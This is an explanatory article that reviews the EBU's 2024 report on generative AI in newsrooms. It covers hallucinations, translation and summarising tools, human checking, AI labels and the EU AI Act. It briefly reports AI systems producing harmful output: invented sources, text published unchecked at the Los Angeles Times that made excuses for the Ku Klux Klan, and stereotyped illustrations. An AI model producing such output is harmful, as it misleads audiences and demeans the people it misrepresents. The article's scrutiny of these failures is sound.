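# The EBU News Report 2024, "Trusted Journalism in the Age of Generative AI"

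## What the report is and how it was made

*Trusted Journalism in the Age of Generative AI* is a guide for people who run newsrooms. It covers generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video from patterns in large amounts of data. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), a Geneva-based alliance of public service broadcasters, published the report in June 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT became public. The journalist and researcher Alexandra Borchardt led the work, which draws on interviews with 40 media leaders and academics.

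Public service media, such as the BBC, Germany's ARD and France Télévisions, are broadcasters with a legal duty to serve the whole public. They are usually funded by a licence fee, a levy or taxes. The EBU has 113 member broadcasters in more than 50 countries, according to a company announcement in the trade press, 4RFV's *Moments Lab Partners with EBU to Accelerate Live News Distribution* (2026). It publishes a News Report every year on one large topic. Earlier reports covered climate journalism and the future of the television news bulletin.

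### Why public broadcasters were careful

Losing trust does more harm to a broadcaster that everyone pays for than to a newspaper. The newspaper can keep selling to readers who still trust it, but people who stop believing the broadcaster's news will also ask why they should fund it. Kai Gniffke, then chairman of ARD, told Borchardt (2024) in *AI is an incredible accelerator of change*, "We must guard this trust like the apple of our eye." Gniffke had recently opened a meeting with a video of himself in which an AI had him greeting everyone in six languages. He enjoyed watching himself speak fluent Mandarin with perfect lip movements, but then realized that the same software could show Joe Biden announcing an attack on Russia.

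Trust in the news media was already low, and AI was adding to people's suspicions. Davies (2024) reported for Euronews that about 40 per cent of people trusted the news media that June, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University. Nic Newman, a senior research associate at the institute, told Borchardt (2024), in *Transparency is important, but the public does not want AI labels everywhere*, that 70 per cent of news executives in another of its surveys expected AI to lower trust further.

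There was also a hopeful argument that if the internet fills up with fakes, people may go back to the news outlets they know, as many did in the first year of Covid. Newman thought this possible, and Gniffke was counting on it, at least for ARD. Two years later, the overall numbers don't show it. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) gives the institute's latest figure for trust in news as 37 per cent, the lowest since 2015. But that is an average over all news, so trust in public broadcasters could still have risen.

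None of these people wanted to keep AI out. Gniffke told sceptical colleagues that if public broadcasters didn't learn to use it, they would leave it to others less committed to democracy, and he disliked the idea of limiting change with red lines. Manuela Kasper-Claridge, editor-in-chief of Germany's international broadcaster Deutsche Welle, did set some limits. She told Borchardt (2024), in *You can’t look at GenAI too fearfully*, that her newsroom would not publish photorealistic AI images or any AI output that a journalist hadn't checked. Within those limits, she wanted her staff to find as many uses for AI as they could.

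The EBU had started work on generative AI a year earlier. In June 2023, its task force on the subject gave member broadcasters what the EBU (2023) called a "need-to-know-now briefing". Its subjects included editorial workflows, credibility, misinformation, cybersecurity and ways of testing the available tools. The 2024 report went to a wider readership because anyone could download it.

### How a language model comes to make things up

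A language model, the type of generative AI behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly adding a word or piece of a word to the text so far. At each step, it uses what it learned from its training text to compute a probability for every possible next piece, then picks one. If a reporter asks for a study on rents in Lisbon, the likely continuation is a surname, a year and a title that sounds like a housing study, whether or not the study exists, because no step in this process looks it up. The result can be a hallucination, which is a false statement or invented source that the model presents as fact. This is why Borchardt, in an article for the European Economic and Social Committee that followed the report, called hallucinations a feature of the technology rather than a bug.

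The same article opens with a deliberately provocative contrast between journalism, which is about facts, and generative AI, which calculates probabilities. The contrast is a little too neat, because training text repeats well-known facts many times, so the most likely next word is very often the true one. But this also makes the errors hard to catch, since a wrong date among nine right ones reads just as smoothly. Developers can reduce the errors by having the model search for documents first and answer from those, though it can still misread them.

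Jane Barrett, who handled media news strategy at Reuters, told Borchardt (2024), in *We have to educate ourselves about AI*, that the AI models of the day were like a Formula One car, which even a good driver needs training and a team of technologists to drive. She thought the models were no quick solution for an organisation whose product is accurate statements.

### Who wrote it, and from what material

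The EBU (2024) announced the report on 24 June 2024. Oxford University's repository lists Borchardt's *Trusted journalism in the age of generative AI* (2024) as published on 25 June. It also lists the review status as "Reviewed (other)", so someone reviewed the text, but it did not go through an academic journal's peer review.

Borchardt's background is in newspapers and management more than computing. Avid's *The Generation Game* (2025), a podcast page from a maker of broadcasting software, credits her with more than 25 years in newsrooms, 15 of them in leadership roles. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute, Olle Zachrison and Kati Bremme researched and wrote the report with her, according to her later article. The EBU's announcement also lists Justyna Kurczabinska, Ed Mulhall and Yolène Johanny as supporting the work.

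Besides the 40 interviews, the report contains 15 case studies, 14 interviews in question-and-answer form, and checklists for managers. The case studies cover topics such as synthetic voices, live subtitling, translation and managing online communities. Nineteen organisations, including the EBU itself, shared their experience for them. Nine are public broadcasters, among them the BBC, Radio France, the Finnish broadcaster Yle and Australia's ABC. Most of the others are newspapers and news sites, such as *Aftonbladet* in Sweden, *VG* in Norway and the *Daily Maverick* in South Africa. Eight of the nineteen are Nordic and four come from outside Europe, so the selection is more Nordic than the EBU's phrase "from different continents" suggests.

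The EBU also published interviews from the series on its website between May and August 2024. Borchardt asked everyone many of the same questions, which makes the answers easy to compare. She asked whether generative AI was a game-changer, whether they were delighted or worried, what the biggest challenge in managing it was, whether they had made mistakes, and what was missing from the conversation. Barrett said the biggest challenge was deciding which of the newsroom's many experiments to turn into working tools. Kasper-Claridge said it was keeping more than 3,000 employees at a similar level of knowledge. Gniffke worried that people who wanted to use AI were waiting for instructions from the top.

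The EBU published a follow-up, *Leading Newsrooms in the Age of Generative AI*, on 23 April 2025. Borchardt was again the lead author, this time drawing on 20 interviews. The report complements the first one and concentrates on leadership: how to gain staff support, what to build or buy, and how audiences react.

The EBU does not seem to have released a 2026 edition of the report. It had not done so by March 2026, and there has been no sign of one since. The March information comes from an update to *EBU Releases 2024 News Report on AI’s Impact on Journalism* (Werner, 2024), a post on an AI auditing firm's blog.

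### The guiding hypothesis

According to the EBU's 2025 report, the main idea of the 2024 report was that generative AI can improve the practice of journalism but "might diminish its visibility and therefore further threaten its business models". Visibility here means whether people see that information came from a news organisation, and whether they can reach the original.

The first half is about work inside the newsroom. A broadcaster that can translate, subtitle and summarise cheaply can reach people it used to miss, such as those who read poorly or speak another language at home. Eurovision News' podcast episode *Trusted Journalism in the Age of Generative AI*, in which Borchardt discusses the report with Ezra Eeman of the Dutch public broadcaster NPO, ranks accessibility and inclusiveness as the top gains.

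The second half is about what happens after publication. Search engines used to answer questions with links, many of them to news sites, but now they can write the answer themselves. Readers who are satisfied with that answer don't visit the news site and may never learn who did the reporting. Commercial publishers can't show ads or sell subscriptions to readers who don't visit.

Public service media receive the levy whether or not anyone clicks, so the risk for them is that the public will no longer see a reason to pay it. Newman thought public broadcasters could end up as big winners, or as big losers if their work became harder to find.

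A newsroom can do everything well with AI and still disappear from view, because its visibility depends on what technology companies build and what people find convenient. In her later article, Borchardt criticised executives who were rushing into AI for efficiency. She thought the situation called for more investment in reporting that audiences could tell apart from mere "content". Newman worried that publishers might not put the savings into journalism at all and would "just take the money". In 2024 journalism's loss of visibility was a hypothesis, as the EBU itself called it, and only evidence can show how far it has happened.

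The press release has a more comfortable list of five "key insights":

- Accurate, fact-based storytelling is still essential.
- AI tools can help journalists hold power to account, provided people oversee them.
- News organisations need loyal relationships with their audiences.
- Journalists will go on deciding what to cover and where to put resources.
- Reporting by people, on the ground and in communities, remains vital.

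These are commitments more than findings. Each is about what should stay the same, and it is hard to imagine an interview that would have contradicted any of them. They won't do much to help a manager decide whether to buy a transcription tool, who would need to read the case studies and the interviews for that.

### What forty interviews can show

Interviews with leaders are good evidence of what they intend and believe, but not of whether the tools work. To learn how often AI summaries get facts wrong, someone has to check a few hundred of them against their sources. Measuring savings requires counting the hours worked before and after the tools are adopted, and learning how audiences react requires studying them directly.

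In the published interviews, Kasper-Claridge said that AI translation "has the potential" to save Deutsche Welle a lot of time. Barrett said that training staff to write better instructions for the models had brought "some good successes", for instance in a first edit of copy. Both claims are probably true, but neither of them gave a figure. When Borchardt asked about mistakes in their AI strategy, Barrett said that any change requires communication, but named no mistake. Kasper-Claridge conceded that a large organisation can be slow and that some staff heard about AI projects by word of mouth. They are senior people speaking on the record about their employers, so we shouldn't expect them to volunteer their worst failures.

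The choice of interviewees probably skews the report as well. Newman said in 2024 that most journalists were "not that engaged" with generative AI, while people on the business and innovation sides were hugely engaged. Forty conversations with leaders and experts will therefore contain more enthusiasm, and more alarm, than forty conversations with reporters. The EBU says on its page for *News Report 2025* (Borchardt, 2025) that the newsroom leaders interviewed for that report were "at the forefront" of introducing AI. When Borchardt asked Newman what was missing from the debate, he said the audience's perspective. He could supply some of that from the Reuters Institute's surveys, so the material includes audiences' views at second hand.

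The EBU, which published the report, represents many of the organisations in the case studies. The case studies also include Swedish Radio, where Zachrison, one of the four writers, was working when the EBU (2025) announced the follow-up. The EBU is also in a dispute with the technology companies. Digital TV News' *EBU sets out strategic asks on generative AI and media* describes a separate EBU position paper, "including some red lines", on how AI firms should use and credit its members' content. These interests don't make the reporting wrong, but the hopeful passages about newsrooms and the gloomy passages about Silicon Valley both suit the publisher, so one should read them with the same reserve.

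The EBU plainly claims too much in its press release, where it states that "the evidence points to AI seamlessly integrating into journalism", to the benefit of journalists and audiences. Interviews couldn't establish that. In its follow-up report ten months later, the EBU described a much less seamless integration and found that media companies still did very little cost-benefit evaluation or impact measurement. Simon, who had co-written the 2024 report, called the evaluation of AI projects "still more an art than a science". Anne Lagercrantz, head of the Swedish public broadcaster SVT, said that individual staff had become more efficient and more creative, but "we're not saving any money". The gap in the 2024 evidence isn't only a fault of the method, because few of Borchardt's interviewees would have had figures to give her even if she had asked them all.

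The EBU commissioned the report to help editors, and it is weak as measurement. Liz Corbin, the EBU's director of news, described the series as "practical advice and real-world inspiration", and Borchardt wanted to guide decisions that editors had to make that year, before anyone could run careful trials. Interviews are a sensible way to do that. From them Borchardt learned things that a test of error rates would have missed, such as that Gniffke's staff were waiting for permission, and that he was uneasy about having popular presenters' cloned voices read the traffic news at night, when listeners might wonder whether the presenter ever sleeps. An editor facing the same choices in 2024 could learn from these accounts what others had tried and what had bothered them, and then decide what to check for herself.

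## Choosing uses for generative AI and checking what it produces

Editors can choose among dozens of uses for generative AI, and their choice largely determines how much checking they will need to do. Jane Barrett of Reuters told Borchardt that she sorts the uses into three groups, which she calls reduce, augment and transform. Reducing means taking repetitive work off journalists. By May 2024, Reuters had tried using OpenAI's GPT-4 to do a first edit of a story, extract facts from statements, suggest headlines and translate. Augmenting means getting more out of the reporting, for instance by turning a story into social media posts or a video script, or by searching large amounts of data for new stories. Transforming is a vaguer category, by which Barrett meant asking what each step of newsroom work is still worth once a machine can do it, and how audiences will behave when AI has changed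 the rest of their lives.

Translation appears in two of her groups because a newsroom can use the same software to reduce its work, by translating the same number of stories in less time, or to augment its output, by using the saved time to translate many more. The second use means publishing far more text that somebody ought to check.

Kai Gniffke gave Borchardt a list of five gains he hoped for at ARD:

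- spotting misinformation
- data journalism
- regional reporting, such as telling people in the Black Forest what a development means for their area
- efficiency, such as transcribing speech and indexing archive pictures
- accessibility, such as audio descriptions of what is on screen

Only one of the five is about saving time, but when staff choose the projects, they tend to pick ones that do that. The Canadian public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada set up a fund for AI experiments and approved two of about 50 proposals. According to the EBU's 2025 report, CBC learned that teams left to themselves mostly propose ways to do their current work faster. Ezra Eeman of NPO told Borchardt that official policies had the same bias, and he suspected that newsrooms were missing the largest gains in quality because of it. A year earlier, Barrett had said that the industry probably wasn't looking hard enough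 at transformation.

Danish publishers and researchers have tried to correct for this in a joint project called PIN. The Reuters Institute's *These Nordic newsrooms pioneered AI independently of Big Tech* reports that a publisher using the PIN method defines its general purpose and connects that purpose to a set of values before it starts to develop a tool. The values cover readers, journalism, business and technology, so the publisher would at least have to justify a tool that saves money but narrows what people read.

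### Three uses and their typical errors

The report's eleventh case study is about Magna, an AI assistant for journalists at JP/Politikens, the Danish group that owns the tabloid *Ekstra Bladet* and the broadsheets *Politiken* and *Jyllands-Posten*. *Ekstra Bladet* got the first version of the tools in autumn 2023. Gupta (2024) reported in *How JP/Politikens leveraged early AI expertise to build centralised news products* that the group moved its AI work from that paper to a central unit for all three in January 2024. The unit had 11 full-time staff in a company of about 3,000 when the head of AI, Kasper Lindskow, spoke to Borchardt for the 2025 report.

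According to slides on the Danish website FEMR, the tools can turn a live blog into a bullet-point summary or article suggestions, and a draft into a shorter version, headlines or a fact box. When a journalist asks a question of the news archive, the software searches for relevant articles and then has the model write from them. Lindskow says in Copenhagen Business School's *Danish media take control of AI through PIN project* that Magna helps journalists work more efficiently and does not replace them.

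Lindskow's team found very few factual errors in its tests when the model had articles to work from, though it had expected them to be the main problem. Most of the errors came from outdated archive articles. A fact box may match its source and still name a chief executive who left last month, so editors should also check that the source is current. Tone was a harder problem because models tend to write average prose, so the team wrote separate prompts for each paper. The same request now produces a tabloid answer for *Ekstra Bladet* and a more sophisticated one for *Politiken*.

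At Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR), the public broadcaster in Bavaria and the subject of case 12, a filter sorts readers' comments. Uli Köppen, BR's chief AI officer, calls it one of the first generative AI tools in use in the newsroom. The filter can hold back a fair comment or let an abusive one through, but moderators can reverse either mistake in seconds. By 2025, BR was also working on a digest, a short paragraph above the thread that sums up the main viewpoints. The digest needs closer checking than the filter because, if it leaves out a minority view, the broadcaster has misdescribed a public debate in its own words.

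Manuela Kasper-Claridge of Deutsche Welle, which publishes in 32 languages, was most excited about using AI for translation. The broadcaster developed its own platform, plain X, which puts transcription, subtitling and other AI services into one interface inside the editorial systems. Kasper-Claridge told Borchardt that an editor would still need to check the translations and voiceovers. AI translation can greatly help newsrooms that are short of money. Yle, for example, used it to bring back a Russian-language news service it had lost in cutbacks. But a bad translation is hard to notice, because most of its readers and many of the editors responsible for it can't read the original.

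### Writing rules that staff can use

In May 2024, Reuters had four guidelines on generative AI. It sees the technology as a great opportunity for journalists. It is always responsible for its output, whether or not AI helped to make it. It will be open about where it has used AI, and it will grow more sceptical as synthetic media spread. These principles are sound, but they don't cover whether a reporter may paste a leaked document into a chatbot. Reuters dealt with part of that problem by giving staff a private version of ChatGPT to experiment with.

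Deutsche Welle wrote down more of its rules. Its editorial guidelines say that humans will always be in control of its journalism, and they specify what information staff may put in a prompt. Anyone who uses AI tools must first take online training in data protection. The legal department has its own guidance on chatbots, and the editors can change their guidelines at any time.

BR tried a middle way and had to give it up. Köppen's team gave journalists ten questions to ask themselves so that they could make informed decisions, and was proud of having empowered the newsroom. "But people didn't want that," she told Borchardt. They were short of time and wanted a yes or no on whether they could use AI for images or synthetic voices. Not knowing the limits may also be why staff elsewhere in ARD, the network BR belongs to, were waiting for instructions, as Gniffke feared.

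Checking items one at a time will not catch every fault. Deutsche Welle's tests showed what Kasper-Claridge called "a huge bias" in AI illustrations. When the topic was domestic violence in the Arab world, the software always drew women wearing a hijab. An editor might reasonably approve one such picture, because many women in the region do wear a hijab. The stereotype becomes obvious only when someone compares many pictures. Deutsche Welle's promise to keep a human in control of every piece is therefore weak protection against such bias, and a newsroom that uses AI illustrations also needs to review them in bulk from time to time.

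### Who answers for an error, and how much to check

The 2024 report's answer to unreliable output is human oversight, meaning that a person checks what the AI has produced before anyone publishes it or acts on it. Newsrooms usually call this having a human in the loop. Simon writes in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* that in news this often means an editor who reviews and corrects the first output. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify how long the editor should spend, or whether she should compare the text with its source or just read it through. Barrett said Reuters was still "fleshing out" what oversight meant in practice.

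Under the Reuters rule, a newsroom is responsible for what it publishes, whether or not anyone checked it, and can't blame the software or the company that sold it. Leaving an item unchecked is therefore a decision to accept a risk. A check is worth the time when the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than the value of whatever else the editor could be doing. That harm depends on how often the tool makes errors and how many of them the editor would catch, but mostly on how serious a published error would be. A wrong name in a crime story can ruin somebody's reputation and bring a lawsuit, while a clumsy sentence in a football summary does very little harm.

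The *Los Angeles Times* made a serious mistake when its owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, had the newsroom use a language model to add opposing viewpoints to opinion articles without a journalist checking them first. The EBU reports that some of the published text made excuses for the Ku Klux Klan. Opposing views on politics and race are among the least suitable things for a model to publish without human review.

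Swedish Radio (SR) produces 370 short audio news clips a day. Software transcribes each one and suggests a headline and three bullet points, which an editor always checks before publication. For its automatic podcast transcripts, SR instead relies on a disclaimer that the text may contain errors. Olle Zachrison, SR's AI director and one of the writers of the 2024 report, explained to Borchardt in 2025 that accessibility matters so much to public service media that it "trumps the need of being 100 percent accurate".

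His argument is good if the alternative is no transcript. A deaf person is much better off with a transcript that has a few wrong words than with none, and SR would need at least an hour to check each hour of speech. Live subtitles are harder still because there is hardly any time to correct them. France Télévisions' *franceinfo TV channel extends the subtitling of its live* describes a system that turns the news channel's signal into text and then into subtitles, and reports "particularly positive" feedback from a survey about it.

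But the disclaimer helps deaf readers least, even though SR provides the text for them, because they can't check it against the audio. Radio France asked associations of hearing-impaired people how it should deal with mistakes in transcripts, and its head of digital, Laurent Frisch, said their feedback was very good. The models were particularly bad at names, so Radio France added a second algorithm that compares the names in a transcript with a database of people who are often quoted. Frisch said this eliminated 90 per cent of the mistakes.

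The figure is impressive for what sounds like a simple fix, but Frisch didn't say how many mistakes there were to begin with. The method also works best for well-known people, because a witness to a car crash, unlike a minister, probably isn't in the database. The witness also has no press office to ask for a correction. The BBC had the same problem with footballers' names, which proved "particularly challenging" for a tool it tested that transcribes radio commentary and has GPT-4 write summaries for live text pages. Editors corrected the text before publication, and four trial pages drew more than 900,000 page views.

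### The trouble with checking everything

In the same article, from November 2024, Simon, who had co-written the EBU's report months earlier, objected to treating the human in the loop as a cure. AI's main selling point is that it can repeat a task many more times at little extra cost, but if a person has to approve every result, output is limited to what that person can read.

If a newsroom uses AI to translate more stories, checking them can take longer than translating the original number by hand. In a hypothetical newsroom, translators spend 40 minutes on each of 60 stories a week, or 40 hours in total. If AI writes the drafts and an editor checks each one in 10 minutes, the work takes 10 hours. But if the newsroom has AI translate 400 stories a week, checking them all takes about 67 hours, which is more than the newsroom spent before it used AI. In 40 hours, editors can check at most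 240 stories, however fast the software is.

A manager could tell the editor to fit all 400 into the old 40 hours, which leaves six minutes for each. Simon's other worry is that people often accept a computer's wrong answer without verifying it, and he expects tired journalists to end up "simply approving content because it's easier". The newsroom would still formally have a human in the loop. The public already seems doubtful. In a six-country Reuters Institute survey that Simon cites, only a third of respondents thought journalists always or often check AI output.

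Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has seen people accept AI advice blindly in experiments. In one of her studies, people had to decide whether headlines were real or fake. When they could get the AI's opinion with a click, many simply used it. When the system first asked them a question about the headline, they judged more accurately and stopped accepting its advice blindly. An editing tool could do something similar, for example by requiring the editor to confirm each name and number before the "publish" button works, though this would slow the editor down.

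The more practical reply is to check some kinds of story more often than others. Simon grants that there are "gradients" in how often people need to step in. In the invented newsroom, the editor might check all 100 stories about courts, elections, health and named private people, and every tenth story among the other 300. Those 130 checks would take about 22 hours. Software can meanwhile compare the names and figures in all 400 drafts with the originals, much as Radio France does with its database.

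An editor can learn from a sample how often the tool goes wrong, but sampling doesn't correct the drafts she never opened. If one draft in fifty contains a serious error, about five of the 270 unread stories will be published with one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well she chose the 100. It may be acceptable for match reports or event listings, but many public broadcasters would refuse it for any news. Köppen said of BR, "We can't afford to publish any mistakes."

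Sampling also helps a newsroom catch a later decline in a tool's output before its audience does, which full checking at launch cannot do. SR's headline tool worked perfectly during development and then suddenly stopped giving good results, possibly because the supplier had changed the model.

Some uses also leave little chance of an error reaching the public. JournalismAI's *Scaling local listening* describes how Radio France used Google's NotebookLM to follow its 44 local stations during a farming crisis. Nobody in the national newsroom could have listened to them all. If the software misreports what a farmer said, a journalist can check the recording before using the quote. She won't notice what the software has left out, but she would have missed most of those broadcasts without it.

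Chatbots write each answer on request, and no editor sees it beforehand. SR gave its audience a news chat built on NEO, an EBU system that writes answers only from articles it has retrieved. The chat received more than 1,000 ratings in its first two weeks. About half gave it four or five stars out of five, but 29 per cent gave it one. The Philippine news site Rappler offers a similar chatbot, which has misinterpreted stories even though it draws only on Rappler's own reporting.

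### What newsrooms have done since

By the time of the EBU's 2025 report, staff had often adopted AI faster than their employers. Eeman said the biggest adoption of AI in newsrooms was personal and "very much hidden". The report cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey in which 80 per cent of journalists used AI tools regularly, but only 13 per cent had an AI policy in their newsroom. The gap between use and policy seemed widest in smaller organisations and in the Global South.

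None of the safeguards described so far work when journalists hide their use of generative AI. An editor who doesn't know that a chatbot wrote a reporter's summary will check it as if the reporter had read the document. The reporter may also have given the chatbot confidential material. A ban would probably only make journalists hide their use more, so several organisations built an approved tool instead.

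Yle's tool, YleGPT, is the best documented. Yle opened it to a small group in August 2023 and to all employees in early 2024. It combines several language models with transcription, and Yle offers training alongside it. By 2025, more than 1,000 people, over a third of the company, were using it every week, and more than 80 per cent had tried it. Jyri Kivimäki, who runs the project, said Yle wanted to keep staff from using "shadow AI". A Yle editor also created Jerry the Jargon Officer, which goes through news agency copy and helps make the language clear.

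These numbers show that people like the tool, but a count of weekly users doesn't show whether anyone has stopped pasting documents into other chatbots. The EBU reports in its case study that YleGPT "saves time" but doesn't say how much, which fits the wider failure to measure returns that it found that year. Lindskow estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of newsroom staff at JP/Politikens were enthusiasts and that about the same share had no interest. His unit builds for the 70 to 80 per cent in between, because the enthusiasts will experiment whether or not the company gives them anything. This suggests that an approved tool can make the most difference to that middle group.

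Checking AI output requires skills that using the tools may erode over time. An editor in Southeast Asia told Borchardt that her best writers had got worse since they began drafting with ChatGPT. This is one person's impression, but Peter Archer, who leads the BBC's generative AI programme, made the related point that the assistants are "terrible when you know nothing about" a subject, because you will believe what you get. If AI drafts all the translations for ten years, it isn't clear where newsrooms will find editors who can judge them.

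News organisations were still extending their AI tools in 2026. WAN-IFRA's *How dmg media is building an AI foundational layer for the newsroom* (2026) describes Mail iQ, a set of AI agents at the publisher of the *Daily Mail*. The agents work from journalists' own writing, and people must always validate their suggestions. One agent turns an article's headline, text and pictures into social media posts, which the social media team reviews. The EBU's *Making media multilingual* (2026), which announces a February 2026 radio news webinar, lists NEO and the translation toolbox EuroVOX among its "successful" newsroom projects.

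An editor can't tell from a promise of human checks, like the *Mail*'s, how many errors the checkers miss, and there still seem to be no public figures on this. A newsroom could roughly estimate its own miss rate in a day or two by having a second editor check fifty approved drafts against their sources.

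## Telling audiences when AI has been used

Readers can't see how long an editor spent checking a translation, so newsrooms have to decide what to tell their audiences about AI. They usually use an AI label, a notice that AI helped to make or alter an item. The EBU's announcement of the 2024 report gave five key insights, none of them about labels, and listed the audience's reception of AI-generated content among the report's "important questions". Two of the people Borchardt interviewed held very different views on it.

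### Every use, or only the important ones

Kai Gniffke told Borchardt that ARD must clearly inform its audience about "every instance" in which it had used AI. He proposed openness instead of red lines. ARD could let software produce the weather and traffic reports on night-time radio, for example, as long as it did so transparently. He hoped that people who trusted ARD wouldn't feel they had to question every video. The rule also means journalists don't have to judge which uses to disclose, which would have suited the staff at Bayerischer Rundfunk, who wanted a plain yes or no.

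The rule is so broad that almost every report will need a notice if AI takes over the routine tasks Gniffke hoped it would. If the notices are all the same, viewers won't be able to tell whether AI checked the script's spelling or generated a picture. ARD could avoid this by listing its routine uses on a web page and labelling only the others, but someone would have to decide which uses are routine.

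Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute told Borchardt that transparency is important but that the public wants labels only where AI is "materially important". People were much more comfortable with AI doing back-end tasks, where journalists stay in control, than with AI writing about politics or other hard news. They minded AI writing less in sport and entertainment.

Newman's position fits what people say they want, but "materially" is vague, and the newsroom interprets it. An editor who expects a label to put readers off has a reason to decide that the AI's contribution was immaterial. Readers may also misjudge which uses of AI matter. They might not worry about translation, although a mistranslated quotation can do more damage than an AI-generated illustration.

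### What people say they want

Newman was drawing on the institute's *Digital News Report*, of which he is lead author. The 2024 edition came out a week before the EBU's report. It used surveys of nearly 100,000 people in 47 countries, according to BusinessWorld's *Global audiences suspicious of AI-powered newsrooms, report finds*. Its main finding on AI, according to Arab News' *Global audiences suspicious of AI-powered newsrooms, report finds* (2024), was that people are suspicious of AI-made news, especially on sensitive subjects such as politics. Newman said the scepticism was much stronger in Europe than in the United States.

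The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) has more detail. The polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people online in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) in June and July 2025. The share who said they were comfortable with news depended on who made it:

- entirely AI: 12 per cent
- mostly AI, with a human in the loop: 21 per cent
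- mostly a human, with some help from AI: 43 per cent
- entirely a human: 62 per cent

Views of particular tasks followed the pattern Newman had described. Fifty-five per cent were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar, and 53 per cent with it translating. Only 30 per cent were comfortable with it rewriting an article for different audiences, 26 per cent with it creating a realistic image where no photograph exists, and 19 per cent with it creating an artificial presenter or author. These are averages from an online panel, which under-represents older and poorer people.

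AI labels were still rare. Only 19 per cent of respondents said they saw one on news every day, although 77 per cent used news daily. Half believed that news media use generative AI always or often, yet only about 15 per cent often or always suspected that a newsroom had used it without a label. This is probably because people are mostly thinking of spelling and grammar checks, which they believe journalists use AI for and don't object to. If so, most people aren't yet looking for labels and noticing their absence.

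In a much simpler survey in 2024, Trusting News, an American organisation that helps newsrooms earn trust, found that 94 per cent of people wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. This need not contradict Newman, because people can want disclosure in general without wanting a notice on every headline. Felix Simon told the EBU for its 2025 report that most people want labels on at least some content, but that there is "little consensus on exactly what should be labelled". People see the most need for labels where AI makes it harder to tell a real scene from an invented one.

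### What happens when they get it

Trusting News followed its survey with tests in newsrooms, described in its *New research*. Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota worked with Trusting News on the study. WYSO's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of the news consumers surveyed said they were less likely to trust the story after seeing a disclosure. Adding detail didn't reliably help. According to Trusting News' *Building trust with AI*, some people trusted the story less even when the disclosure contained information they had said they wanted.

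The 42 per cent are people who said that their trust fell, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between readers who saw a notice and readers who didn't. Some respondents were probably objecting to newsrooms using AI at all. Thirty per cent thought newsrooms should not use AI under any circumstances, according to WYSU's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026), and they could hardly say that a notice had reassured them.

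In *Or They Could Just Not Use It?* (2025), Toff and Simon showed about 1,500 Americans news articles that AI had actually written, labelled as such for only some readers. Those who saw the label gave trust ratings about half a point lower on an 11-point scale, but did not judge the articles less accurate or less fair. The drop was mostly among people who already trusted the news more. When the label came with a list of the article's sources, most of the drop disappeared.

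The half-point drop is modest, but it is a concern for public broadcasters. Their news is the most trusted in most European countries, so their audiences include many of the people who reacted worst. The finding on source lists is more hopeful, because a list lets readers check the article for themselves.

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, call this problem the "transparency dilemma". How serious it is depends on whether readers are right to lower their trust. Koloff, in *Rebuilding trust*, distinguishes trust, which people often give to whatever suits their worldview, from trustworthiness, which a source earns by the quality of its work. A label that makes readers more cautious is useful when nobody has checked an AI-written article, but when an editor has verified every line, the newsroom loses trust it deserved to keep.

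Yle is an example of the second case. It labelled its AI summaries as created with the help of AI and checked by a human. "And it makes ..." Jyri Kivimäki told the EBU. He paraphrased them as saying, "you lazy people. Do your work." Yle had to rethink its policy. Kivimäki gave no numbers, and readers who didn't mind the label had no reason to write in. But the readers he described were objecting to staff avoiding work, not to possible errors, so telling them that a human had checked the text could not address their complaint.

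Lynn Walsh of Trusting News thinks newsrooms should disclose their use of AI even if doing so lowers trust. She recommends that they explain what the audience gained from it, such as more depth or versions for more platforms, and link to their AI policy. To follow this advice for an AI summary, Yle would have had to identify a benefit that readers noticed. The Russian-language service that Yle revived with AI translation has an obvious benefit.

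Amy Mitchell, who runs the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) in the United States, was more wary. "Certain kinds of labels can backfire; they can create distrust," she told Borchardt for the 2025 report. Borchardt was among the experts at a meeting CNTI had held on the subject. CNTI's *If, When and How to Communicate Journalistic Uses of AI* reports that some participants thought generic labels can be "very misleading". For example, "Made with AI" may describe a corrected comma or an invented photograph. Labels without a clear purpose could also lead people to ignore the ones that matter, which is the practical argument against Gniffke's "every instance".

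### What a label can't do

In his November 2024 article, Simon argued that neither transparency labels nor a human in the loop would save the news media. There are good reasons to agree. Readers learn from a label that AI was used, but not whether the story is accurate. Labels also come mainly from careful publishers, since people who publish invented news have no reason to add them. Careful publishers may therefore lose some trust to those who don't label their work.

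Disclosing AI use can also look like an excuse. The EBU's 2025 report suggested that too much emphasis on AI might make audiences think a newsroom wanted to pass on responsibility for its mistakes, and that people who trust a news brand simply expect it to answer for everything it publishes, whatever tools it used.

Newsrooms could reduce some of these problems by marking authentic material as well as AI-generated material. Roma Kojima of CBC wants media organisations to take part in C2PA, an industry initiative for attaching a record of origin to a picture or video file. A broadcaster could use the record to show that a photograph came from its own camera. Kojima wants this done in advance because people scroll quickly on their phones and don't scrutinise each image. The record would be less useful for text, which anyone can copy without it.

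None of this justifies hiding the use of AI. Readers who later discover that a newsroom used it secretly will probably be angrier than those who saw a label, although the experiments described here did not test that. Koloff, a standards editor at Australia's ABC, interviewed newsroom leaders and other experts and concluded that disclosure must be "concise and meaningful", because excessive or badly placed notices can confuse people or undermine trust.

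### What the AI Act requires

In the European Union some of this is no longer up to editors. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains two duties for organisations that publish AI output:

- **Deepfakes.** A publisher must disclose that AI generated or manipulated an image, a recording or a video if it resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For evidently artistic or satirical works, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough.
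- **Text.** A publisher must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if the purpose of publishing it is to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The duty to disclose does not apply to text that has gone through "human review or editorial control" if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A broadcaster always holds that responsibility, so it is exempt whenever its text has had that review or control. Deepfakes have no such exception. A broadcaster must tell listeners clearly about a cloned voice, no later than when they first hear it, even if an editor has checked it carefully.

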